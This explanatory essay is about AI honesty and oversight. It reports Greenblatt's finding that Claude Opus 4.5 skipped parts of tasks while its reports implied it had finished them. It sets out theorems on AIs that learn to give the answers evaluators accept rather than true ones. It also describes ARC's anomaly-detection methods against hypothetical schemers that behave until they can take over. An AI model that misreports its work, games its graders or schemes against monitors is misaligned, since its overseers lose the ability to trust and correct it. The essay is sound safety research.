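The text of a denial doesn't reveal its cause. A model might write "That didn't happen" because it never searched, because it searched and rejected what it found, or because its developers trained it to deny certain political events. Sometimes the denial is correct. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, when Russia had shelled it. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign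 propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught the falsehood. Across 30 such questions, six chatbots did better than four search engines.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the chatbots would correctly handle a surprising event that was real. A chatbot that rejected every startling claim would pass a test containing only false stories, but it would also deny a real coup. A test needs both true and false startling claims to distinguish that habit from attention to the evidence, and the people running it must already know which claims are true.

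### Agents that overstate their own work

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, also write reports on what they have done. The model has usually had access to the relevant facts, so a misleading report is harder to blame on missing information. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt described his experience in 2026 with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published experiment, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. On large tasks, it tended to skip the harder parts, then write a long list of what it had done, sometimes with check marks, implying that it had finished.

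If Greenblatt then asked the model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically replied at once that it had not. This suggests that the information was available to the model when it wrote its report. But Greenblatt thinks it is unclear whether the model was aware of the omission at the time, and in many of his examples he couldn't tell how much of the problem came from a lack of ability. He had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, though he often found their reports extremely misleading.

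Having a second AI review the work helped only somewhat. Reviewers sometimes accepted write-ups with false claims about what the agent had achieved, even when Greenblatt had told them which kind of cheating to look for. Their ratings could also be poor guides to real progress, partly because runs in which the agent cheated achieved less but looked better. As in Forum AI's audit, a checker who judged by appearance would have chosen some of the worst work.

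This is the experience of one researcher, Greenblatt, who used the models on unusually difficult tasks that were often hard to check. Opus 4.6 was already better than Opus 4.5. He thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that within a year the problem would greatly diminish, or at least stop being a main obstacle. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it. An AI journalist's report on an unprecedented event could easily fall into that category.

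### What a perfect checker could achieve

These audits judge finished systems, but developers can also use checks during training, by rewarding a model for answers that the checkers find true. Friedl and colleagues consider what this could achieve if the checkers were never wrong. In their example, one of their football referees gets a reward for every call that a faultless video referee judges correct. His best policy is always to make the call he thinks most likely to be right, which is the honest one.

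Friedl and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that a sufficiently capable AI is honest exactly when it is truthful, provided that its observations settle the question. An AI is capable in this sense if it performs almost perfectly however circumstances change. They measure its performance by its regret, δ, the score it can expect to lose compared with the best possible policy.

The proof depends on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They showed that, in almost all environments of a suitable kind, an AI with low regret under every change like the jamming of the wind gauge must have a nearly correct model of what causes what. The model's probabilities can differ from the correct ones by at most Cδ, where C is a constant that depends on the environment. For example, to keep answering well after its gauge jams, the weather reporter has to know how the gauge normally depends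 on the wind.

If the observations settle the question, a correct model gives the true answer a probability of 1, so the AI's own model must give it at least 1 − Cδ. When Cδ is less than one half, the AI finds the true answer more probable than all the others combined, and its honest answer is the true one. For example, if C is 20 and the regret δ is 0.01, the AI gives the true answer a probability of at least 0.8. If the regret is 0.04, that minimum falls to 0.2, and the AI's best guess could be false.

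The theorem also assumes that the AI's answer has no effect on the world it describes. This is reasonable for a weather report, but less so for news of a mutiny, which might persuade other units to join or the government to negotiate.

### Checkers who make predictable mistakes

Real checkers make mistakes, and the consequences depend on whether the AI can predict those mistakes. Suppose the AI journalist's footage makes a mutiny 90 per cent probable and a military exercise 10 per cent. If the editors misjudge one story in ten at random, they will accept "mutiny" with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so the honest answer still has the best chance of a reward.

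If the editors always believe the defence ministry, and the ministry has announced an exercise, they will accept "exercise" every time, so the honest answer earns nothing. Friedl and colleagues call this a learnable mistake. Given what the AI can see, the answer the evaluator is most likely to accept differs from the answer most likely to be true.

According to their Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable AI is an evaluation simulator. In the proof, the AI scores 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's and 0 otherwise, so a fully capable AI gives whichever answer is most likely to match. Where the evaluator makes a learnable mistake, that answer is not the one most likely to be true. The AI's model of the world is accurate enough for it to believe the truth, so its answer is dishonest.

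Friedl and colleagues define an AI as dishonest if it gives even one dishonest answer, so one learnable mistake is enough for the theorem to apply. The same AI could still answer honestly on every question that its evaluators judge correctly.

Greenblatt's explanation of Claude's behaviour has a similar form. He tentatively guesses that training on tasks that are hard to check rewarded the model for skipping parts where it might visibly fail and not mentioning the omission. If graders regularly overlook a missing part but penalise a failed one, a model can learn to exploit that. His account doesn't confirm the theorem, since he could not observe the training, but it suggests that predictable mistakes by graders are a practical concern.

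### Two journalists with the same record

Developers might try to avoid the problem by training only on events that the editors can judge without error. Suppose they train two AI journalists this way. Journalist A reports what it finds most probable given its footage. Journalist B reports what its editors will judge to be true. The training set contains a million stories. For each one, the editors sent someone to the scene and reached the right conclusion, and both journalists reported the story correctly.

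Then an armed column sets out for the capital. The journalists have footage from dozens of cameras showing soldiers seizing a headquarters. The editors have watched two clips and read a ministry statement about an exercise.

| Event | What all the footage supports | What the editors conclude | Journalist A's story | Journalist B's story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood, in training | Flood | Flood | Flood (marked true) | Flood (marked true) |
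| A football match, in training | Home win | Home win | Home win (marked true) | Home win (marked true) |
| The armed column, after training | Mutiny | Exercise | Mutiny (marked false) | Exercise (marked true) |

The journalists' stories now differ, but the editors wrongly conclude that Journalist B is the reliable one. If they use their marks for further training, they will teach Journalist A to behave like Journalist B.

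Lemma 1 of Friedl and colleagues covers all cases of this kind, not just those about honesty. Suppose two goals call for the same behaviour in every training situation, but in some other situation the best way to pursue the second goal is very bad for the first. If the training method may produce any AI that performs perfectly in training, it may produce one that pursues the second goal. The proof uses an AI that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere. Its behaviour in training is also ideal for the first goal, so the method may produce it, but its behaviour in the other situation is bad for the first goal.

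Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty by comparing the goal of giving the most probable true answer with the goal of giving the answer the evaluator would give. The two goals call for the same answers in training if the evaluator is never wrong there, but they differ if the evaluator would be wrong in even one situation outside training. A training method that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable AIs may therefore produce the evaluation simulator, even though all its feedback was correct.

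The truth about a mutiny usually comes out, and the developers can then correct the marks and add the event to the training set. That would penalise Journalist B, but not an AI that had learned to predict what better-informed editors would conclude. Theorem 5.2 applies to that AI as long as those editors could still be wrong about something.

Better information narrows the gap. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. An editor who sends a reporter to Rostov similarly gets more direct evidence. But access to the data is not always enough. In another of their examples, a drone sends its operator all its laser measurements of its surroundings, but the operator can't interpret them. Editors might likewise be unable to interpret an AI journalist's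 footage, even if they had every hour of it.

### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on the word "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it may produce either of them. Once we grant this for Journalists A and B, it is unsurprising that the method may produce B. The theorem's main contribution is showing that perfect feedback does not remove the ambiguity.

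Actual training methods may favor one journalist over the other, because some rules are easier for a network to learn than others. If describing footage is easier than predicting editors, training will tend to produce Journalist A, but the reverse could also be true. A journalist that predicts its editors has to model them as well as the event, while one that describes the event has to translate everything it has worked out into terms that people use. The theorem gives no reason to expect either result.

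The theorem also doesn't give the probability of a bad outcome. It would still be correct if a method produced an honest journalist 999 times in 1,000 and an evaluation simulator once. The audits can't supply that probability, because they count false or badly sourced answers without establishing what the assistants believed.

The theorem also doesn't rule out using information from inside the model, because Friedl and colleagues represent an AI only by how it behaves in each set of circumstances. Feedback based on how a network computes its answers could favour an honest network over an evaluation simulator that behaves identically in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest that such feedback might come from interpretability methods, which are attempts to work out what a network is computing.

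Another idea is to reward honesty, as some auctions do, but Friedl and colleagues explain why this does not solve the problem. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. The auctioneer already knows that bidders want the object and gives it to the winner. But an AI journalist's developers do not know in advance what it will aim for, because training shapes its aims, and once it is at work a true story may bring it no reward.

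### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. An AI journalist might write several pages of notes on its footage and then a story. Editors would learn more by reading the notes too, but the network produces them word by word, through the same kind of calculation that produces the story. The notes may not describe that calculation accurately.

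If evaluators mark the notes as well as the story, Theorem 5.2 applies to the two together. Journalists A and B could both write notes that the editors find convincing throughout training, and so get the same marks. If evaluators leave the notes unmarked, training has less direct influence on how they look. Journalist B might then reveal itself by writing, "The editors will expect a flood," but training doesn't require it to write this down.

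Incriminating notes are more informative than innocent ones. If the notes read "The cameras show a mutiny, but the editors won't believe it" and the story reports an exercise, the editors have strong evidence of suppression. Notes that describe the footage and conclude that it shows an exercise are weaker evidence of honesty, because either a journalist that had misread the footage or one that was predicting what its editors would believe could have written them.

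Greenblatt's experience is some reason to be cautious about what models write while working towards a result. He found that Claude typically left out parts of a task without stating a reason anywhere in its output. When it did give excuses for stopping early, he found it hard to tell whether it believed them. He suspects that much of this behaviour comes from learned habits combined with motivated reasoning and confabulation, in which the model gives a plausible explanation that isn't the real cause. If so, even notes written without intent to deceive could mislead an editor.

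Claude admitted the omissions when Greenblatt asked about them, and an editor could also ask the AI journalist whether it had left anything out. But an evaluation simulator would admit the omissions the editor already suspected and deny any others.

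## What would it mean for a model to report "for the usual reason"?

The theorems of Friedl and colleagues don't rule out methods that examine a model's internals. One such method is mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, proposed in November 2022. He tried to make the vague idea of "the same mechanism" more precise by asking whether the explanation of a model's normal outputs also accounts for a new output.

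### From a pattern to a reason

Christiano's post for the Alignment Research Center returns to the predictor in the SmartVault. The predictor's videos keep showing a diamond on a pedestal. This requires a particular arrangement of millions of pixels, views from several cameras that agree, and a diamond that looks much the same from one frame to the next. A network with random weights would almost never produce such videos, so something about the predictor's calculation must explain them.

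One explanation is that the developers trained the network to match reality, and in reality the diamond stayed where it was. Christiano instead wants an explanation that refers only to the network's weights and inputs and shows how the calculation leads to those videos. This explanation would differ between networks. A simple network might treat the diamond as a basic object that stays put unless something moves it. A more complicated one might simulate light bouncing off atoms, so that the diamond's permanence follows from the physics.

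The trusted set here consists of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and nobody has tampered with anything. Developers find the explanation, which Christiano calls π, for why the diamond appears in those cases. When the network predicts a diamond on a new input, they test whether π still explains the prediction.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and the picture doesn't change. If the explanation π is that the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, then π no longer applies, because the arrangement was not stable. Christiano argues that π would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because they settle back after small disturbances, but the swap was an enormous disturbance that the robber engineered to leave everything looking the same.

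The result depends on how detailed the explanation is. If π were only that pixels tend to stay the same from frame to frame, the swap would fit it perfectly.

For the AI journalist, the corresponding pattern is that its stories match its footage in detail. When the footage shows eleven lorries heading north, the story describes eleven lorries heading north. The usual reason might be that the network detects vehicles, counts them and turns the count into words. If it invents a convoy of eleven lorries, the number must come from somewhere else.

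### Dividing an output into two parts

Christiano also states the problem more formally. Let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output on an input x, such as how strongly the journalist's story asserts that an armed column is on the road. Let E[f] be the average of that number over the trusted set. On a new input x*, the output differs from the average by f(x*) − E[f], and the aim is to divide this difference:

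f(x*) − E[f] = the part that the normal explanation covers + a remainder.

A large remainder means something other than the usual reasons produced the output. Christiano poses the division as a research problem and gives no formula for the remainder, but it is easy to calculate in a simple enough model.

In this invented example, the journalist's score is f = 2c − 5g, where c is the evidence of an armed column in the footage and g measures allegiance to the government. In training, c averaged 0 and stayed between −2 and 2, while g was always 0. A positive score leads to a story that reports a column, and a negative score leads to a story that says the road is quiet. On the trusted set the average score is 0, and the explanation "the score is twice the camera evidence" accounts for every story.

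| Story | c | g | Score f | Covered by 2c | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet road, faithfully reported | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Mutiny, faithfully reported | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Column, suppressed out of allegiance | 1.5 | 1 | −2 | 3 | −5 |
| Column, invented out of hostility | −1 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 5 |

The mutiny is far outside anything in the training set, but the explanation fully accounts for it, so the detector lets the story pass. In the third row, the explanation predicts a score of 3 but the model produces −2, so the detector flags the remainder of −5. An alarm based only on the scores would flag the faithful report of the mutiny, which scores 8, and pass the suppressed story, whose −2 matches the score of an honest story about a quiet road.

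This is harder in a real network, which lacks the toy model's two labelled features. An explanation of a real network would also leave small remainders even on trusted stories, so developers would have to choose how large a remainder should set off the alarm.

There is also a problem of principle. The full formula, 2c − 5g, explains the suppressed story perfectly and leaves no remainder at all. A complete description of a network accounts for everything the network does, good or bad. For the method to work, the explanation must include only what was at work on the trusted set. The variance of the score, which measures how much it varies from story to story, shows what that was:

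Var(f) = 4 Var(c) + 25 Var(g) − 20 Cov(c, g).

Cov(c, g) is the covariance of c and g, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Since g never varied in training, the last two terms are zero, and all the variation in the trusted stories came from the camera evidence.

### A check that never varied

Filan put a harder version of this problem to Xu. He imagined an AI that forms the same plan every day, to behave well before day 50 and take over the world on day 50. It then looks up the date and does what the plan requires. On day 50 it follows the same procedure as on day 3, so it isn't clear that its mechanism has changed.

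Xu replied that an explanation of the AI's good behaviour would have to include why its check on the date never led to harm. Suppose training runs to day 40 and the AI then works until day 60. Anyone who examines the AI after training will find the check and see that it did no harm because the date was always earlier than day 50. Xu calls this fact a lemma, the mathematical term for an intermediate step in a proof. On day 50 the lemma is false, so the explanation no longer holds and the detector raises an alarm. Nobody needs to know beforehand what the AI will do when the check gives a different result.

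In the toy model, "g is 0" is a lemma of the same kind. The score equals 2c only as long as it holds.

Filan worried that, described abstractly enough, an AI always waiting for its chance is always doing the same thing. For example, "it carries out its plan" is true on both day 3 and day 50. But this doesn't explain why the AI behaved well in training, because an AI that carries out its plan could do anything. An explanation that makes good behaviour the expected result has to include the date. Xu's answer therefore requires a standard that rules out vague explanations, and neither he nor Christiano had a formal version.

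Christiano hopes the same approach would expose an AI that is honest only for strategic reasons. Such an AI might use the same parts of its network whether or not it is lying. In training, its answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. Once it starts to lie, its answers also vary for strategic reasons, so an explanation that treats honesty as fixed would no longer account for its answers.

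Xu's rule can raise false alarms. A model that had only seen dates before 2024 would set off the alarm on New Year's Day 2024, and an AI journalist that reports faithfully might set it off the first time it covers a coup.

### When the trusted set contains several reasons

A real model might have thousands of reasons for producing the same kind of output, and a few bad ones could have gone unnoticed in the trusted set. As a precaution, Christiano suggests that developers choose a small number ε that they are confident exceeds the share of trusted cases with bad reasons behind them. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set might be the complete set of good ones. The detector flags a new output if even one such set fails to explain it.

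Suppose that in 90 per cent of the journalist's trusted stories about convoys, the network recognised vehicles in the video, in 9.9 per cent it recognised engines on the soundtrack, and in 0.1 per cent it copied a claim from a ministry statement. The developers cannot tell which of these reasons are good, but they set ε at 0.5 per cent. Video and sound together cover 99.9 per cent of the stories, which is enough, while any set of reasons without both covers too little. The detector therefore passes new stories based on video or sound and flags those that the journalist copied.

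If the developers set ε at 0.05 per cent, it would take all three reasons together to cover enough, and copied stories would pass. If they set it at 10 per cent, video alone would be enough, and the detector would flag every story based on sound. So to choose ε, the developers need a good estimate of how clean the trusted set is. Even a good estimate may not be enough if there are very many good reasons. Christiano gives an example with a billion equally common good reasons and an ε of one in a billion, where the detector could not tell any one of them from tampering. He considers such errors mild and manageable.

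The method also requires reasons to be made of separate parts, like the terms of a sum. If developers could draw the boundary between good and bad cases anywhere, they could always draw one that excluded the new story, so the detector would flag everything.

### Explanations that fall short of proof

All of this assumes that a network's behaviour has an explanation that a computer can check. A mathematical proof would qualify, but nobody expects to prove that a large network describes convoys correctly. Testing the network on many examples would show that it usually does, but not why.

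In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for something in between, which they call a heuristic argument. It relies on a rule mathematicians already use informally. If we know how probable two things are but nothing about how they are related, we treat them as independent and multiply the probabilities. For example, about 1 in 9.2 numbers near 10,000 is prime, so the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime for a number x in that range should be roughly 1 in 85.

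Such an estimate can always be revised. The same reasoning gives 1 in 85 for x and x + 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so above 2 they can never both be prime. For x and x + 2, the known corrections are much smaller and raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of that quantity. Each argument supplies a connection that was missing from the previous guess. An explanation of a network's behaviour would then be a set of arguments that makes the estimate agree with what the network does.

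A network's calculation consists of many simple steps, so the estimator can carry its guesses through them one at a time. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the expression (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are independent random inputs, each with a mean of 0 and variance of 1. The first bracket has a mean of 0 and the second has a mean of 1. If we treat the brackets as independent, the mean of their product is 0 × 1 = 0.

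But z₂ appears in both brackets, so they tend to rise and fall together. The exact rule for the mean of a product is

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The covariance of the two brackets is the variance of z₂, which is 1, so the estimate becomes 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct. Here the argument is an instruction to keep track of the covariance that the brackets have because they share z₂. An estimator can go further and track cumulants, a family of statistics that includes means, covariances and relations among three or more quantities.

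A large network has far too many covariances to track, and treating the missing ones as zero can produce impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, as do Y and Z, but nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. If the estimator sets it to zero, its estimate for the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. A better guess for the missing covariance, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, gives 0.42. Christiano and colleagues don't know how to make such repairs efficiently in general. They list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have and know of none that has them all.

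True arguments can also make an estimate worse. Suppose three unknown numbers are each 1 or −1, and the estimator puts their sum at 0. Someone proves that the first number is 1, and the estimate rises to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the estimate is now further off. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who chose arguments in order to mislead would usually succeed. This matters in the journalist's case because the person or program searching for the explanation of its stories could pick one that makes a fabrication look normal.

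An explanation can also be correct but useless. One could explain the journalist's record by recalculating each of its million trusted stories, but this explanation would not apply to any new story. Christiano and colleagues think a good explanation should leave little to be surprised about, including the explanation itself, so they suggest penalising long ones. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* calls this idea surprise accounting and presents it as an informal framework with many details still missing.

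### Two other ways to test a reason

Christiano thought that causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, might also supply the explanations. A researcher starts with a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for some behaviour, and how. The researcher then replaces the activations that shouldn't matter under that hypothesis with activations from other inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour should hardly change. The more of the behaviour that remains, the better the hypothesis.

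In the toy model, the hypothesis is that only c matters. The researcher takes the value of g from a randomly chosen trusted story, where g is always 0. The faithful mutiny report still scores 8, but the suppressed story's score changes from −2 to 3, so the hypothesis doesn't cover it. An advantage of causal scrubbing is that people can run it on actual networks. But it tests a hypothesis that someone has already found, and finding one that covers a large model's behaviour is itself a search problem. Christiano expected it to run into much the same difficulties as heuristic arguments.

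In a 2023 talk, Neyman described a version that predicts the model's reward. Researchers first find features of the activations that explain why the model does well on the trusted set. When the model earns a high reward on a new input, they try to predict that reward from the same features. If they can, the model has done well for the usual reasons; otherwise, they flag the case. In the journalist example, the reward might be the editors' approval. Researchers would flag an invented story that the editors liked if the features that explained the journalist's earlier successes, such as the number of vehicles in the footage, didn't predict that approval.

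Neyman gives two reasons why it may not be enough to skip the explanation and just look for unusual activations, which would be simpler. One is that some activations influence the output far more than others, but a simple outlier detector weights them all equally. Suppose we added a feature to the toy model that measures how dark the footage is and has no effect on the score. The detector would then flag an unusually dark night as readily as a sudden allegiance.

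The other reason is that the anomaly may lie in a combination of activations. Suppose three activations are always 1 or −1, and their product is 1 on every trusted story. A new story has the values 1, 1 and −1, so the product is −1. Each value and each pair of values has appeared in trusted stories before. If the four permitted combinations are equally common, a detector that measures distance from the average gives the new story the same score as the old ones. Only someone who knew that the product mattered would notice the change. Neyman mentions a product of three activations as an example of a simple feature that an explanation might involve.

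None of these methods requires a person to understand the explanation. It could be a mathematical object so large that only a computer can check whether it still applies. This makes the task easier than describing in words how a network thinks, but it also means an alarm may come without a reason that an editor could follow.

### What became of the programme

At the end of 2022, ARC was spending about a third of its research effort on formalising heuristic arguments and another third on using them to detect anomalies. The remaining step was to find explanations for actual models, and Christiano thought there was a good chance this was impossible. ARC has since moved further from the original plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account published by ARC, lists MAD as an optional ingredient. According to the researcher, nobody has turned the idea into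 a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. The researcher could not begin to describe how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. The idea was "mostly on the back burner", though many colleagues remained optimistic about it.

ARC now concentrates on why models perform well at all. Its researchers try to estimate how a network will behave on average, or how often it will do something catastrophic, by analysing its weights instead of running it on examples. They call such an estimate mechanistic. They haven't defined this term exactly either, but their rule of thumb is never to assume that behaviour they haven't seen resembles behaviour they have.

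The overview illustrates the rule with the task of estimating an average over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, roughly a billion. Each number counts as 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and gets a total of 40. A pollster would divide by 1,000 and estimate 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts with a default guess of zero for every number, changes only the 1,000 it has checked, and divides the total by a billion, so its estimate stays almost exactly zero. An editor who followed the same rule would not expect the next story to be accurate just because 1,000 earlier ones were, but would need a reason found in the network itself. This is a sensible precaution because the journalist might behave well only when someone is checking.

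Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) made progress on a restricted version of the problem in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons, basic networks in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next, and estimated the average output by carrying cumulants through the layers. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, this was more efficient than running the network on random inputs, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger when estimating the probability of rarer events, which is encouraging for estimating the risk of rare disasters.

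But Wu and colleagues used networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. Training would fill such a network with learned structure, which an explanation of the journalist would have to capture. ARC's researchers acknowledge in their overview that they do not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. The evidence from language models is more mixed. In an experiment on small language models described in ARC's earlier overview, a method inspired by heuristic explanations estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did, but it did not beat methods that search for inputs that trigger those outputs.

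Christiano has since returned to lead ARC, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he gives it about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the pattern, so that the kind of training that produces a network could also produce an explanation of it. He gives the second bet a less than even chance. He also thinks that if the programme fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

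The 10 per cent is not an estimate of the chance that MAD will work. Christiano's ambitious goals are to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, to extend this to models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to predict behaviour that sampling could not reveal. The kind of detector he proposed in 2022 would need these explanations and a method for deciding whether they apply to a particular story. Less ambitious detectors, which approximate an explanation with simpler statistics, might still be useful. But according to a reply beneath the post, ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

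Success might instead let editors estimate how likely it is that a team sent to the scene would contradict the journalist's story. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that one could use an explanation to estimate how likely an investigation would be to find something badly wrong, and that this estimate should jump when the model starts to misbehave. He says the explanation would never yield a statement such as "the model is trying to take over".

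This would not help if the journalist's deception, or someone else's tampering, would also fool the team. Christiano accepts that one would then have to refer to the causes of the observations, as his original proposal was meant to do, and not just to the observations themselves. He still believes mechanistic explanations would help with this, but ARC has not spent much time on it recently because he expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all.

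## How could a detector tell an unprecedented event from a new way of reporting?

Even if ARC found an explanation of how the AI journalist produced its trusted stories, the developers would still have to decide how far a new story could depart from that explanation before the detector flagged it, because no two stories come from exactly the same calculation.

If "the same mechanism" is defined narrowly, every real novelty sets off the alarm. An explanation such as "it recognises cars and lorries and counts them" doesn't cover the first tank, so the editors couldn't rely on their journalist on the day of a coup. Under a broad definition, the alarm may never go off. "It does whatever serves its aim" covers both honest reporting and the later lie of a journalist that was honest only while honesty served its aim. When Filan raised both problems, Xu called them "the heart of the issue".

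### Larger numbers, new years and new games

Xu's comparison with a network that has learned to add uses an easy case, because the same procedure works for every pair of numbers, however large. Dates are harder, because the detector might raise an alarm just because the year has changed to 2024.

Filan added the case of Sydney, Bing's chatbot, which argued with users who insisted the year was 2023. No user had told it that in training, and he thought such a change could affect much of what a model does.

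He then replaced the journalist with a robot that runs the loyal part of the Russian military. The robot has never had to consider what to do when part of its own army mutinies. It may still follow general principles of reasoning, but it is now applying them to new problems. Similarly, a person who takes up chess has to start thinking about tempo and position. The player could be described as still looking for good moves, as in every other game, but Filan objected that a description general enough to cover learning chess would also cover an AI that always waits until it can take over.

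Xu accepted the objection and offered a harder case, in which a meteor is about to hit the Earth and people want their AI to do something extraordinary to deflect it. The AI might instead decide to rebel while everyone is distracted. Both responses would be unprecedented, so a detector can't tell them apart by novelty alone.

### Why a million good examples help only in familiar conditions

Xu divides the problem in two. In the in-distribution half, new cases come from the same source as the trusted ones, so developers can list every mechanism in the trusted set and flag everything else.

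A short calculation shows why this produces few false alarms. Suppose the trusted set contains N stories and the journalist uses a certain harmless mechanism in a share p of all its stories. The mechanism causes a false alarm if it is missing from all N trusted stories and then appears in the next one. The probability of this is

p(1 − p)ᴺ.

A common mechanism will almost certainly be in the trusted set, and an extremely rare one will hardly ever appear. A false alarm is most likely when a mechanism occurs in about one in N stories, where N is the number of trusted stories. The probability of a false alarm is then about 0.37/N. With a million trusted stories, that is one false alarm in about 2.7 million stories.

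This agrees with Xu's estimate of roughly one in N, but it covers only one rare mechanism. If the journalist had 1,000 harmless mechanisms and used each about once in a million stories, about one story in 2,700 would set off a false alarm, a rate a newsroom could probably tolerate.

The trusted set also limits how often the journalist can fabricate stories in familiar conditions. If it fabricated three in every million, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of finding no fabrications in a million stories. If it fabricates more rarely than that, the mechanism behind the fabrication will probably be missing from the list, and the alarm will catch it when it appears. All this depends on the trusted stories being faithful, which Xu told Filan he was assuming.

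People would inspect each flagged story and add its mechanism to the list if it proved harmless. Xu thinks this could work where the world changes slowly and people can take their time. For example, an editor could hold a story about a mutiny for an hour while someone telephones Rostov. In his post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano also accepts that developers might just flag unfamiliar situations for closer oversight. He notes that this is inadequate where even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or where people can't judge the flagged case.

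In the out-of-distribution half, the source has changed, so the calculation no longer applies. After a successful coup, the journalist might write about checkpoints and decrees every day for months. For every story, it might then need a harmless mechanism that it used once in a million peacetime stories, or never. The false alarm rate could be as high as 100 per cent, however many peacetime stories the trusted set contains. The editors would also have to check the flagged stories when checking was unusually difficult, and if they wrongly cleared a fabrication, they would add its mechanism to the list.

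Xu thought solving only the in-distribution half would catch some deceptive AIs but would not be very useful for ELK. He told Filan he would be surprised by this partial success, because if the approach worked at all, it would probably work for both halves.

### Nanobots and unfamiliar drills

David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, became very sceptical of this programme. He explains why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a sequence of posts that ARC introduced on its own blog. He cautions that he never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking and may have misrepresented parts of it.

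In Matolcsi's version of the diamond-in-the-vault example, a robber builds a swarm of nanobots, or microscopic robots, which lift the diamond from its pedestal. The AI shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. Nobody has tampered with the cameras, but nothing like this happened in the trusted set. Matolcsi doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this defence and still exclude sensor tampering.

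Others at ARC agreed that nanobots would probably cause a false alarm if the detector had only a set of examples to rely on. Matolcsi suspected that a robber with a slightly different drill would also be enough, while they expected it would take something stranger. For a newsroom, this could determine whether false alarms came once a decade or every morning. But Matolcsi was not sure the disagreement had a definite meaning, because nobody had an algorithm to test. An ARC researcher who replied to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* listed false alarms among the three objections that seemed most serious.

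### A schemer's usual reason

Matolcsi also worries about an AI that behaves well only as a means to power. It takes each action because that action currently serves its long-term aim, and it finally turns on its operators for the same reason. The problem is worse if the AI was already taking small subversive steps that nobody noticed. A journalist with a secret allegiance might have slanted coverage of the government for years before denying a coup, so the journalist's trusted stories would already contain a mild form of suppression.

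Christiano answered a similar objection in the comments on his Alignment Research Center post, using the idea behind Xu's reply about day 50. An explanation of the model's behaviour in training can treat its decision to tell the truth as fixed, and a later lie would not fit that explanation.

This answer catches the schemer by defining the mechanism narrowly, which brings back the false alarms. Suppose the journalist also checks whether the government still controls the capital, and throughout training it does. An explanation could treat that result as fixed too, and the first faithful report of a coup would then set off the alarm. The answer also assumes that the trusted set contains only honest reports. If the journalist had slanted one story in a hundred, an explanation that treats "tell the truth" as fixed would fail to account for those stories.

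ARC's researchers have also had to consider whether an explanation could take a model's honesty for granted. Some facts have no deeper explanation within the network, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". If "the model tells the truth" could count as one of these facts, a schemer's decision to be honest for now would never appear in the explanation. One reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that it could not count, because a schemer deceives on purpose and its honesty is therefore the result of a calculation. An explanation that assumed only facts with no deeper explanation within the network would have to include that calculation. Matolcsi still could not see how to search for explanations that reliably covered scheming without also spending effort on countless irrelevant details.

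In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, and to take as given only facts about the data from outside. The researcher called the new answers bolder and more falsifiable, though not necessarily more comforting.

### A slow model as the standard

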